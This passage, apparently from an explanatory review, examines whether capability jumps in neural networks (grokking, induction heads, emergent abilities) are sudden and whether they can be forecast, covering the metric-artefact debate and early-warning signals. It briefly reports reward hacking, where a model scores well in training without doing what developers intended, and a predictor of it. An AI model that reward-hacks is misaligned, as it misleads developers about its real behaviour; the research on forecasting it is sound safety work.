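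To find out whether induction is a necessary stage, researchers would have to suppress it more completely during training. They could combine HAPAX with disabling any head that starts to copy, including heads that read from a neighbouring position, and disable the same number of random heads in a control model. They would need to train both models with several seeds, well past the point where function-vector heads normally appear. If function-vector heads formed on time and few-shot accuracy on tasks with new answers stayed the same, induction would not be a necessary stage for those tasks. If both arrived late or not at all, while the control model developed normally, the stepping-stone explanation would have much stronger support.

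## Whether the jumps are sudden, and whether they can be predicted

In both grokking and the formation of induction heads, a network acquires an ability within a limited stretch of training, with little sign of it beforehand in the usual measurements. People cite both findings as evidence that a dangerous ability could appear in a large model without warning. Olsson and colleagues wrote that networks sometimes acquire abilities such as multi-digit addition abruptly, so "undesired or dangerous behavior could emerge abruptly" too. Their example was reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well in training without doing what its developers wanted. They cited earlier work on reward hacking and did not study it themselves.

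### From a phase change to a warning

The argument has four steps:

1. Networks acquire some abilities abruptly.
2. The measurements that developers usually watch, such as the training loss, give no sign that the change is coming.
3. Dangerous abilities develop in the same way as the abilities researchers have studied.
4. A dangerous ability could therefore appear between one safety test and the next, without warning.

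An abrupt change can still be predictable. Water freezes abruptly, but at a known temperature. Similarly, Aoyama and colleagues' formula uses two settings that developers choose before training to predict when induction heads will form. Whether developers notice a change also depends on how often they test the model. The phase change that Olsson and colleagues observed lasted about 2.5 billion tokens. Testing every 500 million tokens would have caught it under way, but testing only the finished model would have missed it. The third step has the least support, since copying a repeated name or adding numbers modulo 97 has little in common with planning a cyberattack.

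### Three meanings of "sudden"

An ability can appear suddenly in training, if a network acquires it within a small share of its training steps. It can also appear suddenly with size, if small models lack it and larger ones have it. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) uses this second meaning, defining an emergent ability as one "not present in smaller models but […] present in larger models". It concludes that extrapolating from smaller models is not enough to predict such abilities. Finally, the jump can be only in the score, if the model improves steadily but the chosen score hardly changes until late.

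Grokking and induction heads are mainly evidence of sudden change during training, rather than with increasing model size. Power and colleagues used a network of fixed size. Olsson and colleagues saw the phase change at roughly the same point in training in every model with more than one layer, so anyone who had studied a small model could have expected it in a large one. The only size threshold was that a model needed at least two layers.

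### How an all-or-nothing score creates a jump

Suppose a correct answer has ten tokens, and the model has the same chance p of getting each one right. If errors are independent, the chance of getting the whole answer right is p¹⁰:

| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 4 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3 | 2.8% |
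| 80% | 2 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 1 | 34.9% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90.4% |

The number of wrong tokens falls at an almost constant rate, but nearly all the gain in whole answers comes in the last two steps. A small test makes the jump look even sharper. A model that answers 0.1% of questions correctly has a 91% chance of getting none right on a 100-question test, so the ability seems absent.

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue that this effect can explain the reported jumps with model size. They tested four models from the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion weights, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. On answers of four or five digits, accuracy jumped as the models got larger. When the researchers scored the same outputs by how many tokens needed to be changed to correct them, the improvement was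 smooth. With more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance.

They also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of 204 tasks for language models. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that others had claimed to find there appeared under one of two scores. One requires an exact match with the right answer, and the other gives credit only if the model assigns the right option the highest probability. For LaMDA, a Google language model, jumps in the second score disappeared when the researchers switched to a score based on the probability of the right option.

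The paper concludes only that emergent abilities "may not be a fundamental property" of scaling. Schaeffer was less cautious in an article by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, saying that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

### Replies to the metric argument

Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* collected several replies. Jason Wei, who had compiled a list of emergent abilities, argued that in arithmetic only the right answer matters. The same is true of many dangerous tasks, since a malicious program with one wrong line may not run. Even so, a score that gives partial credit could show developers that a model is getting closer to full success. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, pointed out that Schaeffer and colleagues had not explained how to predict which scores will jump,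 or when. Finding a smooth curve after training all the models does not show that researchers could have predicted it.

Alex Tamkin of Anthropic replied that some jumps remain even with continuous scores. Later work supports him. The 2025 survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* reports that some discontinuities persist when models differ only in their random seed. Their scores form two peaks, because each model tends to end up either good or bad at the task. Barez and colleagues describe a method that groups training examples by how the loss on each one changes. It identified concepts that a model learned abruptly, although the total loss showed no sudden change at the time.

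The metric argument does not explain the jump seen with induction heads either, because the token-loss difference is a continuous measure. Aoyama and colleagues compared several measures in one model, and all of them changed abruptly at about the same time. Accuracy rose slightly later than the others because it does not change until the correct token ranks first, even if that token has already climbed from 50,257th place to second.

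### What a logarithmic axis does to a curve

The scale of the horizontal axis can also change how sudden a rise looks. Suppose accuracy rises in a straight line from 0% at the start of training to 100% at step 100,000. A logarithmic axis places steps 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 equally far apart, and the accuracies at those steps are 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 100%. On this axis, the same steady rise looks flat for most of its length and then steep.

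A logarithmic axis makes changes late in training look more sudden and early changes look more gradual. In Power and colleagues' division run, held-out accuracy rose mainly between steps 100,000 and 1,000,000, which is nine-tenths of the run but only a sixth of a logarithmic axis that starts at step 1. The induction-head phase change came early, between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens in a run of 300 billion. That stretch takes up less than 1% of a linear axis but 12% of a logarithmic one that starts at 1 billion.

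Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, looked for a transition on a linear axis. They trained a model with 3.6 million weights to predict Shakespeare one character at a time. Several statistics of the words it produced shifted together when it began to write words instead of fragments, although the loss showed no transition. But one of these statistics was the number of correct words, and a word counts as correct only if every character is right. Steady improvement per character could produce much the same curve, so this is weak evidence of an abrupt change inside the model.

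### Progress that the loss does not show

A network can still be learning during a genuine plateau in the loss. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) studied sparse parity, the odd-or-even task with a few relevant bits that Prieto and colleagues also used. If three of 50 bits matter, there are 19,600 possible sets of three, and a guess that includes two of the right bits predicts no better than one that includes none. The networks trained on new random examples at every step, so they could not simply memorise them. Most went through a long plateau before their error fell rapidly.

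Barak and colleagues found gradual progress in the weights during the plateau of such a curve. One simple measure, the largest change in any weight since the start, revealed this progress and distinguished it from training on random labels. Two other results are evidence against the idea that the network searches at random until it gets lucky. A random search should sometimes succeed almost immediately, but no run did in a million trials. The time to success also depended mostly on the starting weights, not on which examples the network saw.

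They proved a related result for a simplified network that splits the bits into k equal groups, each with one relevant bit, and multiplies k weighted sums. As in Singh and colleagues' product of three numbers, the relevant weights hold each other back while they are small. The share of the training time that remains once the error falls below 49% is at most proportional to

m^(1 − k/2)

where m is the number of bits in each group and k is at least 3. With four relevant bits, this limit is proportional to 1/m, so groups ten times as large cut it to a tenth. Nearly all the learning time then passes while the network is barely better than guessing.

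The plateau also depended on the type of network. In two of the wider networks, whose neurons computed powers of their input, the error fell in a straight line from the start. Barak and colleagues call their setting heavily idealised and leave open how far the results extend to real tasks.

### A sudden drop in ordinary language training

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, found a similar order of events in BERT, a model that learns by filling in words hidden from a text. Its loss fell steeply between steps 20,000 and 30,000 with each of three random seeds. At the start of this drop, some attention heads abruptly began to link grammatically related words. In "builds ugly nests", one head might link "nests" to "ugly" and another might link it to "builds". Accuracy on BLiMP, the grammar test that Muckatira and colleagues also used, jumped only afterwards.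 The changes were still abrupt when the researchers used continuous scores and when they plotted the changes against weight norm instead of training steps.

To test whether the grammar ability depended on these heads, Chen and colleagues added a penalty to the loss for attending to grammatically related words. A model trained with this penalty throughout never acquired the more complex grammatical abilities. This is stronger evidence than timing alone, but the penalty also makes it harder for the model to get information from those words for any purpose. When the penalty applied for only the first 3,000 steps, the model was better at step 100,000 than one trained without it, though the advantage was no longer significant after longer training.

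Anyone tracking these heads would have seen them change before the grammar scores jumped. The heads were less useful for predicting how good the model's grammar would become, because the strength of their attention pattern did not correlate with the model's abilities across random seeds.

### A measure found afterwards and a warning given beforehand

Researchers usually find signals of a coming jump by looking back after it has happened, as Nanda and colleagues did with restricted and excluded loss. To predict a jump, they need a signal they can measure during training and a threshold set in advance. They also need to test the signal on runs in which the ability never appears, to check for false alarms.

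Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, proposes a signal that does not require knowing the circuit. At intervals during training, Xu took one step on a batch A and then one on a batch B, repeated this in the opposite order from the same starting weights, and compared the results:

defect = distance between the two end points / (length of step A × length of step B)

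If the gradients are the same at every point, the order makes no difference and the defect is zero. A large defect means the loss surface has become strongly curved. Xu set the alarm to go off when the defect exceeded both 20 and ten times its early value.

In small transformers that learned to track the nesting depth of brackets, the alarm came before grokking in all 15 runs that grokked. On SCAN, which involves turning commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, it came before grokking in 11 of 12. Another signal, based on how much of the weight change lay along a single direction, came before grokking in the bracket task but after it in SCAN.

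Xu's formula for the length of the warning on SCAN is less useful as a forecast:

warning time = 0.149 × (grokking time)^1.18

The formula requires the grokking time, which is what a forecaster wants to know. For runs that grok after about 39,000 steps, it also gives a warning time longer than the training that precedes grokking, although the slowest run took about 115,000 steps. The signal may show that a network is likely to generalise, but the formula does not reliably predict when.

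### Forecasting induction heads run by run

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested forecasts more strictly by training 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, with the same settings but different random seeds. Aoyama and colleagues' formula would give all of them the same formation point, but they learned to copy repeated sequences at different times, between steps 5,650 and 7,400. Howe's warning signal was a first-layer head reaching a score of 0.10 for attending to the previous token.

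The models learned to copy in almost the same order as their alarms went off, with a rank correlation of 0.977, and the median alarm came 975 steps ahead. A threshold on the training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only about 50 steps of warning, when the change was already under way. Howe used 15 of the models to set a forecast window 300 steps wide, and the other 15 all learned to copy within their windows.

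Howe then fixed the rule before training new models. The rule was right in all 10 runs with a wider model and less repetition, and in 9 of 10 with a different artificial language. It gave no false alarms in runs where induction heads could not form because the text had no repetition or the model had only one layer.

The rule failed in a third language, designed so that knowing the previous token was useful even without induction. It gave a false alarm in all ten runs that could not form induction heads. Howe removed the false alarms by also requiring a slight improvement in copying, and the revised rule gave a median warning of 1,900 steps.

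The fixed window also failed when Howe halved the learning rate, because the time between the alarm and the ability became 2.27 times as long. The revised rule predicts that the ability will appear at 1.11 to 1.36 times the step of the alarm, so an alarm at step 5,000 gives a forecast of steps 5,550 to 6,800. This rule was right in all five runs at a new learning rate, but the test was fairly easy because the window, 1,250 steps in this example, is about four times as wide as the original one.

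Howe also reports failures to predict grokking. On one set of arithmetic tasks, no method gave useful warnings while keeping false alarms to 5%, because networks that never generalised showed stronger signs of progress than those that were about to. Another signal appeared to give 34,200 steps of warning, but a follow-up test showed that it mostly reflected changes Howe had made to the training.

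These are the clearest forecasts of a transition, but they come from a single-author preprint and concern an ability whose precursor was already known. Howe found that the previous-token head also came first in public Pythia, OLMo and OLMo-2 models. Those models have too few early checkpoints, and too few runs with the same settings, to test forecasts for individual runs.

### Forecasts in larger models

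Barez and colleagues review attempts to forecast other behaviour. In one method, researchers fine-tune small models on a task, which makes the ability appear at a lower level of general capability. They measure how this shift depends on the amount of fine-tuning data, and use the trend to predict whether models trained with up to four times as much compute will have the ability. This method addresses abilities that appear suddenly as models get larger, but its range is short. The two largest models that Schaeffer and colleagues tested differed 26-fold in the number of weights alone.

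Another model predicts reward hacking, the example Olsson and colleagues gave, from measurements during training such as how varied the outputs are. Its ROC-AUC is 0.82, meaning that it gives a randomly chosen case of later reward hacking a higher risk score than a case without it 82% of the time. This is much better than the 50% expected by chance, but the model would still make many errors. Researchers have also used small samples of queries to estimate how often an existing model will show rare misbehaviour over up to a thousand times as many queries, but this does not predict new abilities in future models.

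Barez and colleagues say that nearly all demonstrations that internal changes precede changes in behaviour are still retrospective, and that forecasting of broader transitions relevant to safety is underdeveloped.

### Evidence that would support the warning for large models

To show that dangerous abilities appear abruptly in large models, developers would have to choose a set of these abilities before training and test for them at closely spaced checkpoints. They would need to score both partial and complete success and plot both scores on a linear axis. If partial success rose steadily long before complete success, better tests could provide a warning. If both jumped between neighbouring checkpoints, even for abilities chosen without regard to whether they were likely to jump, the results would directly support the first step of the argument.

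To test whether the jump can be predicted, developers would have to publish an alarm rule before training and count both missed abilities and false alarms. Howe's method is hard to copy for frontier models, because developers usually have one run per model and no comparable runs in which the ability cannot form. Filtering the training data might provide such runs. Barez and colleagues describe a project that removed text related to biological hazards from the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights, and these models did not acquire the targeted knowledge. An alarm for that knowledge should stay silent in a filtered model and go off in an unfiltered one before the model can use the knowledge.

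Finding a precursor for the alarm to detect is harder. Researchers understood the induction-head circuit before Howe built a forecast on it, but most dangerous abilities have no known precursor. If carefully designed alarms repeatedly missed abrupt changes in large models, there would be good reason to fear that dangerous abilities could arrive without warning. Alarms that worked would give developers time to pause training and test the model, even if such abilities still arrived abruptly.
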